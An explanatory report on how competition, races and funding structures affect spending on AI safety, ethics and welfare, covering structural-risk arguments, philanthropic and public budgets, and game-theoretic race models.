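# How competition and economic structure shape the funding and priority of AI safety, AI ethics and welfare

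## What do "structure", "race" and "luxury" mean in this debate?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and governments that fund and regulate it, often say that they care about safety, fairness and decent treatment. How much money, staff and time they give to those aims depends partly on their leaders' values and partly on the conditions those leaders work under, such as how close the nearest rival is, what investors reward, what the law requires and when the budget runs out. Economists, political scientists and AI governance researchers have tried to work out how much these conditions matter on their own. Some expect competition to displace protective work almost regardless of who is in charge. Others think competition does little damage, or even helps, because customers dislike dangerous products.

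OpenAI's release of its AI model GPT-5.2 in December 2025 shows the kind of situation they have in mind. The month before, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, which competed directly with the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" inside the company. He put off several other projects and moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5.2 came out within weeks, although some employees had reportedly asked for a later date so that they could improve it further (*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*). An OpenAI executive said that the code red had helped the release along but had not determined the week it came out, and that the company had worked on the model for many months.

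Outsiders cannot settle who was right, and the employees may have wanted a better product more than a safer one. Either way, people who knew the system well wanted more time with it just after a rival had released something good. Each extra week therefore hurt the company's competitive position in a way it would not have if the rival had been a year behind.

### Safety, ethics and welfare, and who pays for them

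Extra weeks could go to AI safety, AI ethics or AI welfare. AI safety is work to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of human control of AI systems, for example by testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon. AI ethics is work on fairness, privacy, labour, accountability and other effects of AI on people and society. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how biases that systems had learned from large datasets were already distorting decisions in credit markets and criminal justice. AI welfare is work on whether AI systems have interests of their own, whether they could be moral patients, and how people should treat them if so. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, as most people think a dog's do.

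Developers pay for most of the work that requires close access to unreleased models, because they control that access. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined internal data and interviewed staff in 2026 at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic invited it to do so, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Governments pay for regulators, research grants and public testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Philanthropists support nonprofits and independent researchers, and they matter most where neither customers nor governments ask for the work, as is usually the case in AI welfare. Universities employ many of the philosophers, lawyers and social scientists who study AI ethics, though much of their project money comes from governments, donors and companies.

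In this report, "care" means the money, staff and time that an actor devotes to protecting humans, animals or AI systems, and the limits it accepts in order to protect them. For a developer, care involves more than paying salaries. Askell and colleagues also count limits on performance, such as a cap on the speed of a self-driving car, and lost revenue, as when a company refuses to build a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties. A company can also lose its lead through delay.

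### The structural view

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to how analysts sorted AI harms into misuse (a person uses a system badly) and accidents (a system behaves in a way nobody intended). Both labels direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, so the remedies are limited to that step too, such as punishing the user or training the engineer. Similarly, when a company releases a product too early, people usually suspect that its leaders cared too little or knew too little.

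The two political scientists wanted analysts to look further back, at structure, meaning the arrangement of rivals, rewards, rules and budgets that makes some choices costly whoever makes them. Their historical illustration is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to bring on a war that few had planned. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. (Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.)

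Their example from AI is a crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. It might have helped if the engineers had been more capable, or if the unit's survival had not depended on impressing him.

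States can face the same pressure. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said he expected his country to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed.

One way to tell a structural explanation from one about bad values or ignorance is to ask whether a different person in the same job would have chosen differently. The explanation lies mostly with the engineer if a more scrupulous or better informed one would have left the brake on, and with the job if nearly anyone would have switched it off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the problem to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

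A replacement may not help. She may make the same choice, because caution would cost her unit its budget. Or she may choose caution but change little, because a rival releases an equally risky system a month later. Anthropic has made the argument about rivals itself. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic report, a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind technically and commercially without achieving its broader safety aims.

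One critic, commenting on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that Jess Whittlestone helped to write, disputed that the Uber story is about structure. The critic found it hard to believe that the engineers did not know the car would become less safe, and argued that they chose to put appearances ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves that their jobs left them no choice. That objection seems sound but incomplete, since pressure can explain a choice without excusing it. The post's main author replied that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often comes from a complicated mixture. The post also treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a category of risks, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk.

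Events in 2026 suggest that economic structure does not fully determine what companies do. In September OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. In October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company had held back its Mythos model for four months, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. On 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, to strengthen security and alignment (making a system behave in line with human values and intentions). Anthropic was moving well over 100 people to that work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic's shares still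 closed 15.9% higher that day, WPXI reported, though many other factors can affect one day's price.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it and the societies that govern it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts rather than really argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

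Who the leader is clearly makes some difference. But six weeks is a short delay, and Amodei described even that as substantial. He wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and asked for enforceable law because he did not think voluntary commitments were sufficient. A leader may be free to wait six weeks but not two years. It seems more accurate to say that structure determines how much a company loses by being cautious, and leaders decide how much of that loss to accept.

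The thought experiment also leaves out how leaders are chosen. Boards and investors choose them, and when competition is close they may prefer people who like speed. A leader's apparent values can then be partly a result of the structure in which she was chosen.

### Races and the pressure to win

Askell and colleagues use "race" to mean a contest to develop a technology in which the largest reward goes to whoever gets there first. A race does not need a finishing line, since companies can compete indefinitely to stay ahead of one another. Not every market rewards being first, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its customers. Askell and colleagues grant that if being first is worth little in AI, companies have less reason to trade safety for speed.

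Even where being first brings a large reward, the pressure to hurry depends on how close the rivals are. It is strongest when they are level, because a developer far ahead can slow down and still win, and one far behind is unlikely to win even if it hurries. Allan Dafoe makes this precise by defining competitive pressure as the rate at which a competitor's chance of winning rises with its effort. If p(x, y) is a developer's chance of winning when it puts in effort x and its rival puts in effort y, the pressure on the developer is ∂p/∂x, which measures how much p rises with a little more x while y stays the same.

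Suppose, purely for illustration, that p depends on the difference in effort along the S-shaped curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − y)).

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), where p is a rival's chance of winning. When the rivals are level, p is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. When one has a 95% chance and the other 5%, the slope is 0.0475 for both, about a fifth as steep. In a pure lottery, effort makes no difference, so the slope and the pressure are both zero, however large the prize.

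The incentive to compete also depends on the size of the prize. The gain from a little more effort is the slope multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing, so even a close contest gives developers little reason to work harder if the prize is trivial. A developer has reason to move a person from testing to speeding up development when that gain exceeds what the testing was worth to the developer. Economists have built formal models of this decision. Competition will protect testing that also makes the product sell better, because it helps the developer win, but it threatens any care that does not.

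By this measure, the leading AI companies are under a lot of pressure. When Amodei announced his delay, he said American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He has an interest in making a six-week delay sound large, but if the gaps are anywhere near as small as he says, a few weeks can change which developer is ahead.

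Closeness explains why one developer might cut back on care. The economic concept of an externality helps explain why the result can be bad for everyone. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others, so the actor who causes it doesn't take it into account. For example, a car with faulty brakes endangers its driver, who can refuse to buy it, but the danger to pedestrians is an externality because they had no part in the sale. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harms. AI creates many of them. A flawed tool for predicting reoffending, for instance, harms defendants, and the court that bought it may never notice.

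A collective action problem is a situation in which all the members of a group would do better if they cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. For example, two petrol stations on the same road would both earn more if both kept their prices up. But each cuts its price to win the other's customers, so they end up with the same customers and less money, while drivers pay less. Askell and colleagues use price wars to show that a collective action problem among companies can be good for the public. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from cooperating to keep prices up.

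In a race to the bottom, competitors cut a standard. Imagine two delivery firms whose drivers check their vans every morning. One firm drops the check and gets its parcels out twenty minutes earlier. The other begins to lose orders and drops the check too. Both end up with their original share of the business, but with worse vans. Askell and colleagues describe the same sequence among AI developers, in which a company that cuts spending on safety improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, giving the others a reason to cut too.

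The drivers in the worse vans carry some of the risk themselves, so a race to the bottom can start without an externality. Competitors will accept danger to themselves to stay in a contest, and they have even less reason to stop if most of the danger falls on strangers.

### Two meanings of luxury

When people call AI safety a luxury, they usually mean that a company does it only when it can afford to. Economists use the word for a good that takes up a larger share of the budget as income rises. If a household's income doubles from $40,000 to $80,000 and its spending on holidays goes from $2,000 to $8,000, holidays are a luxury because they have risen from 5% to 10% of income. If the same household's spending on food goes from $8,000 to $10,000, food is not a luxury, because its share has fallen from 20% to 12.5% even though the household buys more of it.

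Something can be a luxury in one sense but not the other. A family may spend a growing share of its budget on specialist medical care as it gets richer and still regard that care as essential. Cheap sweets are dispensable, yet richer people generally spend a smaller share of their income on them. If safety is a luxury for AI companies in the economist's sense, its share of their spending should rise as revenue grows, which one can test against budgets. If it is a luxury in the everyday sense, it should be among the first things they cut when a rival catches up, and both could be true of the same company.

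It also matters why a resource is scarce. The supply may simply be too small, or competition may create the shortage, as when the front rows at a concert stand up and everyone behind them has to stand to see. The shortage of experienced safety researchers is closer to the first kind, because training them takes years and no truce between companies would quickly produce more. Time for testing is often scarce because of competition. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI suddenly ran short of staff and computing power for its other projects, although it had not become poorer.

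A lead in the AI race is what economists call a positional good, because its value depends on having more of it than others have. Growth does not make such goods plentiful. If OpenAI and Google had both doubled their budgets in 2025, each could have hired more testers, but neither would have gained on the other, and a company that delayed by a week would still have fallen a week behind.

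## How much money and staff go to AI safety, ethics and welfare?

Outsiders do not know what share of their spending AI companies devote to safety each year, so they cannot test whether companies treat safety as a luxury, which economists define as a good that takes up a larger share of spending as income rises. Philanthropists and governments publish more, and their figures show that funding for AI safety is growing fast from a small base. Funding for AI ethics comes in many modest grants, and hardly anyone publishes totals for AI welfare.

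### Safety grants

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

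Grantees often spend a commitment over several years, so $1 billion in commitments in one year does not mean $1 billion of safety work that year. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress.

The largest grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to do alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the $160 million commitment "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", Pirate Wires (2026) reported that July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base, which includes a small budget for grants to others, and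 $52 million depends on successful hiring and on computing needs. Resolution's launch post said it was aiming for 40 to 80 full-time staff in two years. Even with 80 staff, the full grant would be $2 million per person, some of it for computing power.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) offers the widest view of the grantmakers. Manifund, itself a funding platform, listed 13 funders on 1 November. The listed figures add up to roughly $570 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. The funders have about 140 staff in total, who make grants and mostly do no research.

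The 2026 total is less reliable than the 2025 one. It includes $200 million for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. It also counts some money twice. For example, it lists BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, as a funder, but BlueDot itself received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025. Manifund thinks such overlaps do not change the overall picture much.

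Adding recipients' announcements to funders' announcements would make the overlap far worse. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, announced over $30 million of commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which all have their own rows in Manifund's table.

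### Public institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute does safety research as well as testing models. The science department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to "maintain current operations", though any inflation would reduce what the fixed sum buys each year. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without saying over how many years. This would raise the annual budget to £90 million if spread over four years, or to £120 million if spread over two.

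The original £240 million for four years was part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That 12% share is far higher than safety's share in most comparisons with private investment, but the plan is only part of Britain's public spending on AI. UKRI, the main public research funder, committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, and some of that may also pay for safety research.

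The American counterpart is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and by October 2026 it had been given a new name that included "Super Intelligence" (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Reports of its budget differ. Members of the House of Representatives cited $10 million from Congress in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), while NIST officials Gates and Szakal gave $11 million in *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The think tank IFP put the operating budget at $15 million and estimated that the centre needed at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the government's AI plan.

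The administration requested $28 million for fiscal 2027, in a budget that would cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee also advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding. The authorisation would only allow Congress to provide the money later.

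The US government also funds AI safety outside CAISI's budget. According to Manifund, two other federal agencies run a programme called AI Forge with CAISI's help. It gives universities about $1.5 million per award for research on topics such as the control of AI systems and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model).

### What companies disclose

No frontier developer publishes an audited figure for its safety spending, and the partial disclosures are hard to combine into a total. For example, Anthropic moved well over 100 people to security and alignment in late 2026, but outsiders did not learn how many people worked on safety before or after the move.

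Companies also contribute to outside work, often in kind. Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund. OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, HM Treasury reported. These gifts may cost the donor much less than their stated value, because a company that already owns the chips or the model can supply extra use cheaply. By contrast, the leading developers' joint AI Safety Fund, run by their Frontier Model Forum, began in 2023 with a little over $10 million and appears to be winding down.

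The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become a major funder. Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026 for what the foundation calls AI resilience, which includes model safety but also biological and cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people. In June the foundation said it was finalising over $130 million of these grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them.

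### Ethics and welfare

AI ethics has no funder as dominant as Coefficient. Ten large American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, have put more than $18 million into a pool called Humanity AI. By May 2026 they had awarded $8 million to 12 organisations and reserved $10 million for an open call (Cummings, 2026, *10 of the Biggest U.S. Foundations Just Pooled $18 Million*, on the blog of a service for grant seekers). The pool excludes anything those foundations give separately, so it is a minimum for their funding and a poor guide to total funding for AI ethics.

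Grant lists are hard to classify because they can mix AI ethics with other work. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave the ACLU Foundation $500,000 in 2025 for civil rights work that included tests for online discrimination, which is clearly AI ethics. The same list includes $400,000 for modelling tools that help remove carbon from the ocean, a project that does not study or reduce AI's effects on society. Governments also fund AI ethics, often under another heading. Britain's October 2026 package, for example, included £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs.

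For AI welfare, even a rough total would be a guess. In early 2024, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours knew of perhaps a few dozen people working on the most important questions, and of little dedicated funding (*Understanding the moral status of digital minds*). The field grew in 2025, according to The Digital Minds Newsletter. Anthropic hired Kyle Fish to work on AI welfare and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written on whether AI systems could be moral patients. It also arranged for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit in the field, to carry out an outside welfare assessment. A consortium led by Longview issued the first large call for funding proposals on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, appeared newly open to such work.

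These reports describe activity but not how much anyone spent. Longview's fund for digital minds is private, and Longview publishes no amount for it. The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, but its priorities also include AI misuse, democracy and animal welfare. The Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on neuroscience research into how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligent behaviour. That research might one day help people judge whether an AI system is conscious, but counting it would add about $60 million a year to the estimate for a field that may be spending much less.

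### Beside AI investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks private investment in AI, as well as public contracts and grants.

| Item | Amount | Period | Source | What it counts |
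|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, safety | $351 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Coefficient Giving, safety | Over $1 billion | 2026, expected | Coefficient Giving | The same |
| Grant to Resolution | $160 million | Announced July 2026; number of years not stated | Resolution | One grant, $52 million of it conditional |
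| Thirteen safety funders | About $1.85 billion | 2026, expected | Sum of rows in Manifund | Grants and plans, with some double counting |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | DSIT | Planned budget before the extra £120 million |
| US CAISI | $11 million | Fiscal 2026 | Gates and Szakal | Budget of the centre alone |
| Developers' own safety work | Unknown | | | No audited figures |
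| AI ethics, Humanity AI pool | Over $18 million | May 2026 | Cummings | One pooled fund |
| AI welfare | No total; a few dozen people | Early 2024 | 80,000 Hours | People focused on the main questions |
| Capital spending, four companies | About $725 billion | 2026, planned | Tom's Hardware | Data centres, chips and other long-lived assets |
| US private AI investment | $285.9 billion | 2025 | Stanford HAI | Private investment in AI of all kinds |
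| US public AI spending | About $5.9 billion | 2024 | Stanford HAI | Federal contracts, grants and similar agreements |

The most striking comparison in the table is also one of the least informative. Resolution's grant divided by the four companies' capital spending is

$160 million ÷ $725,000 million ≈ 0.00022, or about 0.02%.

That is two cents for every $100. But the grant will probably last several years, while the $725 billion covers one year. If Resolution spent the money evenly over three years, it would spend $53 million a year, and the ratio would be about 0.007%. The grant is also only a small part of safety funding. With the $1.85 billion that Manifund's 13 funders expect to give, the ratio rises to about 0.26%, and including the companies' own safety research would raise it further.

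The larger problem is that capital spending pays for data centres, which also serve ordinary cloud customers, while safety grants pay mostly for people and a modest amount of computing. Resolution, for example, plans no large training runs. Comparing the two is like comparing the salaries of a city's building inspectors with the cost of everything built there that year. Inspection should cost far less than construction, so a tiny ratio does not by itself show a shortage of inspectors. Comparing safety research with other AI research would be more useful, but companies do not publish the figures needed.

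### Why estimates differ about tenfold

Published estimates of annual spending on AI safety differ by a factor of about ten. A few reasonable choices in making the estimates can produce a gap that size, because their effects multiply.

Even for a single funder in a single year, there is no one right number, because the total depends partly on what counts as safety. Coefficient's own count for 2025 is $351 million. Its public database shows $324 million for its fund on advanced AI, and Manifund arrived at $409 million by adding a second fund, which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned each of 89 recipients to one or two causes based on their websites, and put about 86% of the money under AI. Manifund counts the full $35 million.

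Those differences are small, but they can be much larger, as in the British package of October 2026. Its £120 million for the AI Security Institute is clearly for safety. The same announcement included £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for AI-based cyber defence and £70 million for finding weaknesses in computer systems. All three could reduce harm from the misuse of AI, but they would also help against threats unrelated to AI. Counting them all as safety funding gives £415 million, about three and a half times the narrow figure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", which even a narrow count should include.

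Including company research also raises the total. Suppose, purely for illustration, that developers employ 1,000 people on safety and that each costs $1 million a year, including computing power. Adding that $1 billion to the $570 million that Manifund's funders gave in 2025 makes the total about 2.75 times as large. An estimate that includes companies and defines safety as broadly as the British example allows would then be nearly ten times one that excludes companies and defines safety narrowly (3.5 × 2.75 ≈ 9.6).

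Safety spending is even harder to define inside companies. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons protects the public, but it also makes the model easier to sell. Securing a model against theft keeps it from criminals and also protects the company's secrets from rivals. One could count only the work a company would drop if it cared only about sales, but nobody can observe that directly. Auditors check a company's revenue, but no accounting standard defines which spending counts as safety. This leaves developers free to count generously when they want to look responsible, and critics equally free to count strictly.

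Pooled programmes also complicate the totals, because the same money could be counted as public, company and philanthropic funding. The Alignment Project, for example, has £27 million for alignment research and has announced 60 grants, according to AISI, the British institute that set it up. Its backers include the Canadian government's safety institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences.

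### Which trends are firm?

There is good evidence that philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing. Coefficient's giving, measured in the same categories each year, roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026. The four companies' capital spending was due to rise by 77% in 2026, so on current plans safety grants are growing faster than spending on data centres. However, the growth depends heavily on Coefficient, which accounts for more than half of the giving that Manifund expects for 2026.

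Nobody knows whether this funding will last. Much of the optimism concerns people who own shares in AI companies and may give away some of their wealth. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) presents a model that starts from an outside estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. The model then estimates how much of that donors could turn into cash, how much they would pay out, and how much of the payout would go to AI safety, strictly defined. Each step involves a guess, and the model multiplies these guesses together, so errors can compound.

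The trend in public funding is mixed. The British institute's budget had been flat, and it has now been promised an increase, though it is not known how long the increase will last. The American centre's budget will more than double if Congress grants the request. Both budgets are still small compared with general public support for AI. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the US government pledged the money in July 2026 for the use of AI in science, although federal research funding as a whole was set to fall in 2027.

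It is not known whether safety's share of all AI research is rising or falling. The growth in grants isn't enough to tell, because the answer depends mostly on how much developers spend on their own safety work, which they don't disclose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers' research budgets doubled from $50 billion to $100 billion in a year while their own safety spending grew from $2.5 billion to $4 billion. With outside grants included, which rise from $0.57 billion to $1.85 billion in Manifund's figures, total safety spending would nearly double, from $3.07 billion to $5.85 billion, but would fall slightly as a share of the developers' research budgets, from 6.1% to 5.9%. If the developers' own safety spending had grown to $5 billion instead, the share would have risen to 6.9%.

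## Why would a developer that values safety spend less on it when rivals are close?

Developers keep most of their safety budgets secret, but one can still work out when a developer would gain by cutting them. Suppose two equally matched firms are racing to build a powerful AI system. Winning is worth 100 to a firm, losing to a rival whose system works is worth 20, and a disaster is worth 0 to both firms, whoever caused it. Each firm can be careful or hasty. A careful winner causes a disaster 5% of the time and a hasty winner 25% of the time. If both firms make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a lone hasty firm wins 90% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

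If both firms are careful, each can expect

0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 57.

If only one of them hurries, it can expect

0.9 × 0.75 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 20 = 69.4,

and its careful rival can expect

0.1 × 0.95 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 20 = 23.

If both hurry, they are level again but more likely to cause a disaster, and each can expect 0.75 × 60 = 45.

| What the firm can expect | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
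|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 57 | 23 |
| Firm is hasty | 69.4 | 45 |

A firm gains 12.4 by hurrying if its rival is careful, and 22 if its rival also hurries. So both firms hurry, and each ends up with 45 instead of the 57 it would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms care about safety, since the winner would lose everything in a disaster, and both would gain from an enforceable agreement to be careful.

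Hurrying benefits a firm here only because the firms are close. A firm with a better than 75% chance of winning while being careful would be worse off hurrying, even if hurrying made its victory certain, because the added risk of disaster would outweigh the added chance of winning.

The firms in this example care about a disaster only because it would destroy their own prospects. Suppose one firm's leaders also care about the victims, so they value a disaster at less than 0. If the rival is careful, these leaders will be careful too as long as they value a disaster below about −69. If the rival is hasty, they will be careful only if they value a disaster below −1,100, which makes it more than eleven times as bad as winning is good.

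The two thresholds are far apart because the firm's caution reduces the risk much more when its rival is also careful. Caution cuts the chance of disaster from 23% to 5% if the rival is careful, but only from 25% to 23% if the rival is hasty, because a hasty rival will probably win anyway. A developer can therefore value safety highly and still hurry if it believes its own caution would do little to prevent a disaster.

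Between the two thresholds, each firm would be careful if it could count on the other to be careful too. Some leaders of AI companies say they are in this position. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so, and Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes this exchange as its starting point. In its model, two firms compete simply to stay ahead when the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits from going further. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. The executives' remarks are weak evidence that the industry has reached that point, because executives give up nothing by favouring a pause that nobody expects.

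### How a small lead reduces safety

Real developers can take varying degrees of care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams each choose a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum of μ. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its system first. That system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

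A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a firm with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hatred; the firms in the two-firm example have an enmity of 0.8 because winning is worth 100 to them and losing is worth 20.

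Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore gives up if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means that s ≤ Δ/e.

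The leader has no reason to be less safe than that, so its safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With an enmity of 0.8, a leader ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If its lead shrinks to 0.08, its safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these levels are not forecasts. But they show how a leader can become less careful because a rival has moved closer, even if the leader's values haven't changed.

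The result is different if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose that there are n teams, all with the same safety level, and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than losing, so it gains εes/μ. However, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

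s = μ/(en),

and no team can then do better by changing its safety alone. (If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose complete safety.)

Under the formula, more rivals can mean less safety. A team's precautions matter to it only if it wins, and with more rivals it is less likely to win, so it has less reason to take them. When μ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Adding teams also raises the risk when everyone's capabilities are public, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. Adding teams does not raise the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

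Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the chance of disaster rises from 50% when neither team knows either team's capability to 67% when both teams know both. Teams that know they are nearly level can tell that cutting a precaution would change the result, while a team that doesn't know where it stands can't.

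That does not mean developers should hide their progress, because the teams in this model choose their level of safety once and cannot react to one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms advance over time and can see each other stop, so a firm loses less by stopping because its rival can respond by stopping too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. A developer may hurry when it learns that a rival is close, but it may be able to relax if it learns that the rival has slowed down.

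Some experimental evidence suggests that people react to rivals in roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

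The data did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players took risks about equally often whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 players and found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because race position was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when a disaster would ruin both players.

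### Why firms may race even when they expect to lose by it

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) have limited budgets, which they divide between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Spending more on safety makes a catastrophe less likely, but it leaves less for speed, which makes the firm less likely to be first.

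They found that dividing the same total resources among more firms leads the industry to spend more on speed. To use invented figures again, suppose two firms have $5 billion each and spend 60% of it on speed. The industry then spends $6 billion on speed and $4 billion on safety. If five firms shared the same $10 billion and each spent 80% on speed, the industry would spend $8 billion on speed and $2 billion on safety. AGI would then tend to arrive sooner and be more dangerous.

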